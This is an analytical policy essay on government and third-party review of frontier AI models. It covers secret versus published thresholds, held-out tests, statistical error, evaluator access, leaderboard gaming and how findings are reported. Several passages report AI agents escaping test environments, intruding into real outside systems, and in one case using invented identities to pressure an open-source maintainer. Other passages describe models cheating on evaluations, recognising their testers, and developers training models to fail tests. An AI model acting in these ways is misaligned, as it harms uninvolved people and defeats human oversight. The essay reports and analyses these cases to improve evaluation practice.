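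Hiding the scope of a government review can make everyone less safe. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the text of the unpublished American framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts about six weeks later. But evaluators working on the problem cannot find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or wrongly assume that it does.

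The hardest decision is whether to publish the threshold. One argument for secrecy is that developers would aim just below a published number. If a developer does this by making its model worse at breaking into networks, that is the result the threshold is meant to produce. It is a problem only if the score falls and the danger doesn't, for example because the developer has trained the model to fail at anything that looks like a test. A secret threshold does not prevent that, since a developer that wants to cheat can aim for the lowest score it can get. Secret test items are a better defense, and so is having evaluators try to train the missing ability back into the model.

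The other argument, that a published threshold would help foreign intelligence services, is stronger. The threshold may reflect what the NSA knows about the defenses of American networks, and outsiders can't rule this out because they don't know what it is based on.

A government that accepts the intelligence argument could still describe the level publicly in words, such as "takes over a defended company network without human help in a substantial share of attempts," and give the exact number to staff with security clearances at each developer. The White House's order already allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." A description would be less useful than a number to a company near the level, but it would be enough for most companies to see that they are nowhere near it.

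### How a held-out test works

A held-out test lets a review body publish its rules without revealing the questions. The body first writes a specification that covers the skills it will test, the kinds of task, the tools and computing budget the model gets, and the scoring rules. It then builds a much larger pool of tasks than it needs for one review. It publishes a few as examples and draws a random selection of the rest for each model. It retires each task after several uses and then publishes it, unless publication would help an attacker.

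Outsiders need some assurance that the body did not change the test after seeing who was taking it. The body can provide this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test before the review. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing a single word in the file would produce a different string. When the body later releases the retired tasks, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. For tasks too dangerous ever to publish, an inspector with clearance could do the check.

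*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, shows why fresh questions matter. They wrote new problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public test and gave both sets to leading models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. But many of the best models showed little difference. A review body could run the same comparison with its published examples and its secret tasks. In a test for dangerous abilities, the warning sign would instead be a suspiciously low score on the tasks the developer had seen.

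Held-out tests have weaknesses. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can read the questions unless a contract or a sealed test environment prevents it. Two random selections of questions can also differ in difficulty, so the body should run a few older models on both and adjust the scores for any difference. The body also has to own its questions, which was a problem with FrontierMath because OpenAI owned many of them.

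### The American threshold and the lawsuit

The complaint that nobody knows what the US government requires for clearance applies to the unpublished framework as well as the classified threshold. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework, parts of which have leaked, defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

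Even with a definition, "state-of-the-art" is an odd basis for a safety criterion because it depends on how other models perform. A model could stop being covered when a rival overtook it, even though it was just as dangerous as before. The classified benchmark may set a fixed level, but a company that has seen only this definition could not plan around that level.

Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on September 1 after receiving no documents. It argues in its complaint that secret rules prevent ordinary oversight because "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The suit expressly does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even if it fully succeeded, most developers would learn the procedure and how the government chooses trusted partners, but not the thresholds.

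Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identifies as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI labs about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6.

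To withhold the framework, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal deliberation and legal advice. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but a White House official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The exemption could still apply if the government classified the document later, which the rules allow in some circumstances. The deliberation privilege also seems a poor fit, because it protects advice that officials give before a decision, and courts generally don't let an agency use it to hide rules it has adopted. The government could answer that it was still discussing next steps with industry.

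The government has a better case for withholding the messages about trusted partners, which it says draw on confidential customer lists. A company's choice of customers can be a trade secret, and a list of everyone with early access to a dangerous model would be useful to a thief. But the government could still publish the criteria for choosing partners.

### The FRONTIER Act's standard

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, since its standard is public but nobody could tell from it whether a given model would pass. The private auditors it would license (IVOs) would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill's July text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model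 will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The definition of harm is fairly clear, but how to weigh harm against benefits is not. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and thinks the worst disaster it could cause would do $10 trillion in damage. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the result would depend on the assessor's guess.

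The standard also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. This makes sense for society as a whole, but the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers, while a disaster could harm people who never used the model. The definition doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that safer models don't already provide, and that choice could decide the result for a model slightly better than its competitors.

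*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that developers would do the cost-benefit analysis when deciding whether to release a model. It credits the bill with giving the government a way to stop a deployment, but companies with a strong incentive to go ahead would make the first decision. Under the bill, each large developer would also identify its own risk thresholds, and two IVOs with different benchmarks could hold similar models to different standards.

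Supporters consider this flexibility the bill's main strength. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical criteria written into a statute would soon be wrong, and that future rules may have to cover more than the model itself. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and leaving the methods to the verifiers.

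They are probably right about the statute, since Congress could not update a test every few months. But the specific criteria could go into regulations, which are easier to change. The bill already directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for IVO assessments. Those could include common thresholds for the worst dangers, and IVOs could choose how to measure those dangers. The people who write the thresholds would then use the benefit-risk standard as a guide, and it would no longer be needed to decide individual cases.

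Any developer can check in advance whether its model is over the bill's computing threshold, but computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. King points out that better algorithms could let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computing power. King would let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. That would bring in dangerous models below the computing threshold, though a developer would not know for certain that it was covered until it had tested its model.

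### Scores close to the threshold

A published threshold can still be unfair if the test is too imprecise to show which side of it a model falls on. Suppose evaluators give two models 200 independent tasks, and each task a model passes is evidence of a dangerous ability. The threshold is 60%. Model A passes 62% and model B passes 55%, so the reviewer restricts A and clears B.

The 200 tasks are only a sample of those the evaluators might have chosen, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error of the gap between the models is the square root of the sum of their variances:

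√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.049

The standard error of the 7-point gap between A and B is 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −2.6 to 16.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the test has not shown that A is more capable than B. It also hasn't shown that they are on different sides of the 60% threshold, because A's interval runs from about 55% to 69% and B's from about 48% to 62%, and both include 60%. If the models attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task might narrow the interval for the gap, but it would not help show whether either model is above or below 60%.

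If the pass rates stayed the same, a bigger test of about 380 tasks would put B clearly below the threshold. Putting A clearly above it would take more than 2,200 tasks, because A's pass rate is only two points higher than the threshold. Writing that many hard, independent tasks is unrealistic when each one takes an expert hours or days. Small variations on one task don't count as independent, because a model that solves one will usually solve the others.

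Developers can exploit this imprecision by retesting. A model with a true pass rate of 62% would score below 60% on about a quarter of fresh 200-task tests. If its developer could take three such tests and submit the lowest score, the model would get under the threshold more than half the time. The rules should therefore fix the number of tests and count all of them.

A fairer rule would have three outcomes. A model has crossed the threshold if its whole interval is above 60%, and hasn't if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 60%, the result is uncertain and the evaluators test further. A and B would both be in this last group. The criteria also have to set out in advance how to treat a model that is still uncertain when time runs out. It makes sense to treat it as over the threshold when release would be irreversible, as with open weights, and as under it when the harm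 would be limited and easy to stop. Either way, A and B would get the same treatment.

### What false alarms and missed dangers cost

A threshold also has to be judged by the mistakes it produces across many models. Suppose a review body tests 40 models, 4 of which are really dangerous. Its test catches 75% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, the results would look like this:

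| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Not dangerous | 3.6 | 32.4 | 36 |
| Total | 6.6 | 33.4 | 40 |

Only 3 of the 6.6 flagged models, or 45%, are dangerous. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If 20 of the 40 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 15 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones, so 88% of its flags would be right. In the original example, not being flagged lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

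A false alarm hurts the developer first, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. A large company can usually survive a few weeks' delay, but a small one with a single product might not. Customers also lose access to the model, including defenders who wanted to use it to repair their software, as happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June. These losses are easy to see, and the people who suffer them have good reason to complain.

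A missed danger mostly hurts people who had no part in the review, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working. These people don't know in advance that they will be harmed, so nobody lobbies for them while the review body is choosing its threshold. If the body hears only from developers, it will probably set the threshold too high. After a disaster the pressure is likely to reverse, and officials may start flagging nearly everything to protect themselves.

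How strictly a review body should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a missed danger would do compared with a false alarm. If a flagged model has a 45% chance of being dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile on average when a missed danger would do more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. A catastrophe would easily exceed that ratio. But if a missed danger would do more than about 32 times as much harm, the same arithmetic would justify restricting even the models that the test had cleared, and testing would be pointless. A review body should therefore say roughly how it weighs the two errors, even though any figure will be controversial.

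It could also test flagged models again before doing anything drastic. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the average number of false alarms would fall from 3.6 to 0.36, but the average number of dangerous models caught would also fall, from 3 to 2.25. Real tests tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller. Restricting a model briefly during the second test, and for longer only if that test confirms the danger, would limit the harm from both kinds of mistake.

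Nobody knows exactly how many released models are dangerous or how many of those a test misses. Reviewers can estimate the miss rate by giving evaluators models with planted dangers, and the false alarm rate by examining flagged models more slowly and thoroughly. These estimates will be rough, but without them a published error margin accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that the test measures the wrong thing.

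### Changing the criteria

Criteria for AI need to change often because models improve and evaluators discover new dangers. Developers can accept these changes more easily if they learn about them early, have a chance to object, and don't have to meet a rule that did not exist when they submitted their model.

The FRONTIER Act requires public comment before a new rule, a procedure known as notice and comment. Comments can reveal mistakes, such as a threshold that existing harmless software would cross, but they can also give the best-funded companies too much influence. ARI argues that labs' expertise should inform federal standards, but that companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. Publishing every comment with the agency's response would at least show whose advice the agency took. The agency could also pay a few independent experts to comment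 on behalf of people who might be harmed by a missed danger.

The bill also bars retroactive changes to the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication, and would apply only to obligations that arise after that. Because the thresholds could only go up, a change would release companies from the law, and the wait would mainly delay their relief. Developers need this protection more when a safety criterion gets stricter, but the 180-day rule does not cover that case.

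A notice period of 180 days would often be too long for stricter safety criteria. Protect Democracy notes that, before the June interventions, leading developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. A period of 30 to 60 days seems more realistic for a change in the threshold. Replacing test items with others of the same kind and difficulty should need no notice, since developers aren't supposed to know the items.

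Version numbers make changes to the criteria easy to follow. A result might read "cyber criterion 2.1, test set C, 62% plus or minus 7 points," and a public log would explain how version 2.1 differs from 2.0. When the body introduces a new version, it should run several older models on both versions, because otherwise a higher score could mean either a more capable model or an easier test.

Reviewers should judge a model by the criteria in force when the developer submitted it, even if a new version appears before the review ends. The new version would apply to models submitted later and to substantial changes in old ones, such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain the model. The criteria have to define which changes are substantial, or a developer could avoid a stricter version by presenting a new model as an update.

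Some dangers will be too urgent for a comment period. If evaluators discover a type of attack that no criterion covers, the body could adopt a temporary criterion immediately, publish it with its reasons within a few days, and let it expire after 90 days unless the body confirms it through ordinary notice and comment. If a model already on the market turns out to be dangerous, the government may still have to restrict it. The government should then base the restriction on the new evidence about that model and acknowledge that the developer met the criteria at the time.

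## Giving evaluators access and testing every developer alike

Evaluators need enough access to a model to judge it, and to be fair they have to test every developer's model under the same conditions. They mostly get whatever access a developer agrees to give. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

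### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access in terms that most later work uses. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets evaluators retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

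As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models were almost entirely black-box. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter and can miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

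*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access, which works on any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some questions require deeper access. Black-box tests are much better at proving that a model can do something dangerous, which takes only one successful attack, than at proving that it can't.

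| Access | What a reviewer can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Version with safeguards reduced | Roughly how much dangerous ability the model shows when it tries | Whether it is holding back, or would gain the ability with retraining |
| Word probabilities and internal activity | More precise scores, and some evidence of knowledge the answers don't reveal | What retraining would bring out |
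| Weights, or retraining through a controlled interface | How dangerous the model could become after a theft or an open release | How the developer built the model and guards it |
| Source code, documents and staff interviews | Whether the developer's tests and precautions match its claims | What the model can do, unless evaluators also test it |

Evaluators have gained some access since 2024. Besides testing versions with reduced safeguards, they can sometimes read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing or underperforming. This access is becoming more important because models can work out who is testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. A model that knows who is testing it might behave better than usual,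 and evaluators couldn't detect this from its answers alone.

Time is still short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough to run existing tests, but probably not to design new ones, find out why a result looks odd and run the test again. They therefore treat time and information as parts of access, along with the model itself, and propose three levels:

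- Black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- Grey-box access with substantial information, for models with significantly greater capabilities.
- White-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in capability or when the decision to deploy depends on the result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a vague term that the levels are meant to help define. The proposal also matters for governments, because a review that decides whether a model may go on sale calls for the deepest level of access, while modest access is enough for one that only advises a developer.

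### The EU's power to demand access

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 2 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted in July, sets out how this works.

The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the model, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum connection speed. Without one, a provider could formally comply through an interface too slow for thousands of test runs. The provider must also ensure that no other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

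Evaluators' access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Within that limit, it can include source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can match or exceed the access the provider's own employees have. This comparison is useful because a company can hardly argue that a form of access is technically impossible if its engineers use it every day. Article 2 does not mention interviews with those engineers.

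The Commission's most unusual power is over logs, the records a company keeps of who used its systems and how. It can make a provider switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could see the held-out test questions in its logs.

But companies also use logs to notice theft. If someone stole the password of an evaluator with access to the weights while the logs were off, the developer might never find out. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own complete logs and agreeing in advance on a third party to examine them after a suspected leak, though Article 2 doesn't require this.

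CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's note on the March draft, pointed out how broad these powers are and advised providers to prepare early. The word "appropriate" gives providers some protection, because a provider could reasonably object to handing over the weights if the Commission could answer its question through an interface.

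### What developers fear

Leaked weights are the worst case for a developer because it could not get them back. But evaluators can do nearly everything in a white-box audit without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which evaluators run whatever procedures they like on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy its weights. According to their comparison, evaluators can still retrain the model, use its internals to attack it, and study how it works. The risk of theft therefore justifies keeping the weights on the developer's machines, but not refusing access altogether.

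Trade secrets are harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can work out a model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities alone. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries limit such leaks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. In the EU, the Commission must check an outside expert's security arrangements before making an appointment, and can end the appointment if the arrangements prove inadequate.

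Even with these measures, a leak is still possible, and an evaluator who has spent weeks breaking a model's safeguards knows things that criminals would pay for. Some researchers hope for software that would let evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to run.

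The third fear is delay, since a long evaluation ties up the developer's staff and can postpone a launch. Evaluations of more than 20 business days would take up most of the 30-day window in the US executive order. Standard contract terms would save some negotiating time, and so would assigning one person at the company to help the evaluators. Evaluators could also start on a nearly finished version of the model and repeat only the most important tests on the final one.

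### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators' access to a developer's staff depends on whether the staff feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers both sides of the dispute.

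OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," and has not described the violations more specifically.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was the job, and says OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. In the letter, the three also say they fear that how OpenAI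 communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement over safety, and they urge the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate secrets even from an evaluator it has invited, and an employee can break a rule while doing useful work. But a company can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. Either way, the case is likely to make employees elsewhere more careful around evaluators, because they can't tell from OpenAI's explanation what the three did wrong.

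A written agreement before each review could help by listing the subjects staff may discuss with evaluators, naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, and protecting anyone who stays within its terms. Having a single contact person saves time, but that person can also become a gatekeeper, so evaluators should be able to interview staff of their choice without a manager present.

### The same test for every developer

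To treat developers equally, a review body first needs to know that each one has submitted the same version of its model that it releases. In spring 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. Meta had customized this version to please human judges. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the ranking's organizers said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they updated their policies. A review body could ask every developer for a cryptographic hash of the model's files at the time of the test, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the released model's files.

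Evaluators should also test each developer's model for the same number of working days, not counting time when its interface is down. How to give models the same computing budget is less obvious. UK AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators need large budgets of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. A low limit would be misleading even if it applied to every model, because it would hide the ability of models that do best when they work for a long time. Equal token limits can also favor a model that uses few tokens over one that uses many cheap ones. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by testing at several budgets and reporting all the scores.

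Evaluators should set the rules for retries before they see any results. The rules should allow them to repeat a run because a server crashed, but not because the score was surprising. The rules should also cover cheating by the model, such as finding the answer through a fault in the test. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who repeats such runs for one model but counts them as successes for another could change how the two models rank.

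Evaluators can't always test every model under the same conditions, as with the safeguards in the Kimi K3 tests. When conditions differ, evaluators should report the difference and its likely effect, because readers would otherwise assume the scores are directly comparable.

### What private testing did to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of unequal testing. Its users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, which is about 52% for a 17-point lead and 64% for a 100-point lead.

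In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. They saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

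To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer that could keep only the higher score would have gained several places, in the first case without any improvement in the model.

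LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. LMArena is right, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that margin and kept the best score, that score would on average be about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests against the other model, but it matters where many models have nearly the same score.

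LMArena estimates a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' larger estimates come from a simulation and are weak evidence. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena also says that Singh and colleagues chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

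The two sides also disagree about who got access. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It says large labs test more because they build more. This may well be true, but a policy open to everyone can still favor companies that know how to use it and have as many as 27 versions to enter.

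Private testing also gives a developer more user prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The organizers put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Most of the gap comes from definitions, because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and together the two groups received 38.6%.

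Training on Arena data seems to help. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that the test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not carry over to human votes. The result still suggests that a model does better on questions like those it was trained on.

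In September 2025, LMArena's organizers began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, according to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*. They had first planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten versions at once. Under the site's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If a model is ranked shortly before its release, its developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. New votes correct lucky scores fairly well, but developers may still test multiple versions privately, withdraw them and receive the conversations. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions, although Singh and colleagues had suggested three at a time.

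If a developer could run a secret test for dangerous abilities on 27 versions of a model, it could submit the one that happened to look safest, and it would see many of the questions in the process. Developers need to test unfinished models, but they can use published examples for this. Any limit on retests should therefore cover all versions of a model together and be the same for every developer.

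### The reviewer's duty of care

Deep access makes a reviewer responsible for what the model does during the test. In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks. It switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and gave the models open internet access so they would have the tools a human attacker has. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent took actions on the real internet that the test did not require.

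Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

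The models behaved badly, but the test was partly at fault too. UK AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. An error in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed the agent toward other methods, though it also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The activity began on July 25, but nobody was watching the runs live, and general security monitoring picked it up on July 28.

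The institute then responded well. It stopped the tests within about an hour, notified the people affected, published an account a week later and planned an outside review by METR. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI (2026) later said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

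Private evaluators have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that one partner organization had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it internet access. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting records for METR.

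The people at risk in such tests have not agreed to take part and have no contract with anyone involved. A review body should therefore have to show that its test environment is secure before it receives a model with safeguards off, just as a developer has to show that its model is safe. It should also have a plan for warning outsiders and money to compensate them. Safer environments will also affect scores. A model that evaluators test without open internet access has fewer tools than Mythos 5 had in July, so their scores are not directly comparable.

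## Publishing findings that users can rely on

Most users see only the published report of a review, so it has to describe the test well enough for them to know what the result means. Without that description, a score from a sealed test environment can look identical to a score from one with internet access.

### What a usable report contains

| Part of the report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
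| Exact model version and test dates | Readers apply the result to a different or later model |
| Access and safeguard settings | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Tests, tools and computing budget | Nobody can compare the score with another one |
| Results with error margins | Differences due to chance look real |
| What the evaluators did not test | Readers take silence for a pass |
| Who paid, and other ties to the developer | Readers cannot allow for bias |
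| What someone removed, who removed it and why | A censored report looks complete |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, handles the technical items well. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model on its own servers, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users, and warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The report lists which safeguards were off for the American comparison models, and in which tests. It also discloses that math scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Its biology test, it notes, measures how much the model answers and in what detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

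Error margins are easy to misread, even in a careful report. In one report, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges, "± 2.9". The 2.9 is one standard error, so the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 45%. UK AISI and CAISI published a report on Kimi K3 the following week in which the error bars show 95% intervals, so bars of the same length mean different things in the two reports. A margin may also cover only the random variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, or it may include variation from the choice of tasks, which usually makes it much wider. NIST recommends in AI 800-3 that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing their results, which would help clarify what a margin covers.

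The two reports also give GLM-5.2 different scores on the same benchmark for writing software exploits, 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second. Chance might explain the gap, or the evaluators might have changed their setup, but the later report does not mention the difference.

Readers also need to know what changed after the evaluators finished. CAISI dated the GLM-5.2 report July 8, but the report includes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day it was published. The Kimi K3 web page is marked as updated on August 12 but has no list of changes. These edits were probably trivial, and a short change log would let readers confirm that. The Kimi K3 page also has no statement on whether Moonshot saw a draft or whether either government removed anything.

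### Correcting facts and vetoing conclusions

A developer should normally see a report before publication, because evaluators make mistakes and may reveal secrets without noticing. Evaluators should fix errors that the developer can prove, such as writing that they tested version 5.2 when they tested 5.1. If the developer disputes a judgment, such as a finding that its safeguards are weak, it should be able to publish a reply but not to change the text or stop the report. If developers could veto reports, readers would see only the ones that developers could tolerate, and even an honest favorable report would lose much of its value.

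A company that can veto publication can delay unfavorable findings for years, as happened in medicine with the thyroid drug Synthroid. In the late 1980s, the drug's maker paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco to compare it with cheaper versions. Dong found them equivalent. The contract barred publication without the company's written consent, and in January 1995 Dong withdrew an article that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was about to print. The article came out in 1997, about seven years after the study ended.

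AI evaluators have signed similar terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this in the report and added that the other reports on its website had not required such approval. The disclosure helped, but readers still could not tell whether the approval requirement had changed the report. In METR's 2026 assessment of four developers, the companies had no right to approve the report, but they could withdraw unnoticed, which could have much the same effect as a veto.

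A contract can settle most publication terms before testing starts, while neither side knows the result. It could give the developer ten working days to list factual errors and confidential details. The evaluator would decide which corrections to make, and a neutral person both sides had chosen in advance would rule on disputes over confidentiality. The evaluator could then publish without the developer's permission, with the developer's reply attached. The contract should also prevent the developer from withdrawing after seeing the results.

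Confidential information is the hardest part of publishing findings, because leaving out one fact can leave a conclusion unsupported. When that happens, the evaluator should keep the conclusion, state that some of the evidence is confidential, and have someone outside the team confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

In October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic showed how a developer can reply to a review without having a veto over it. UK AISI published its investigation of Claude Mythos 5's conduct during the July testing incident, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, so readers could compare the two. However, contracts with developers don't help when the reviewer's own government stops a report.

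### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI had never published most of its evaluations. It published two joint reports with UK AISI on American models in late 2024. Since then, its main model reports have been about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

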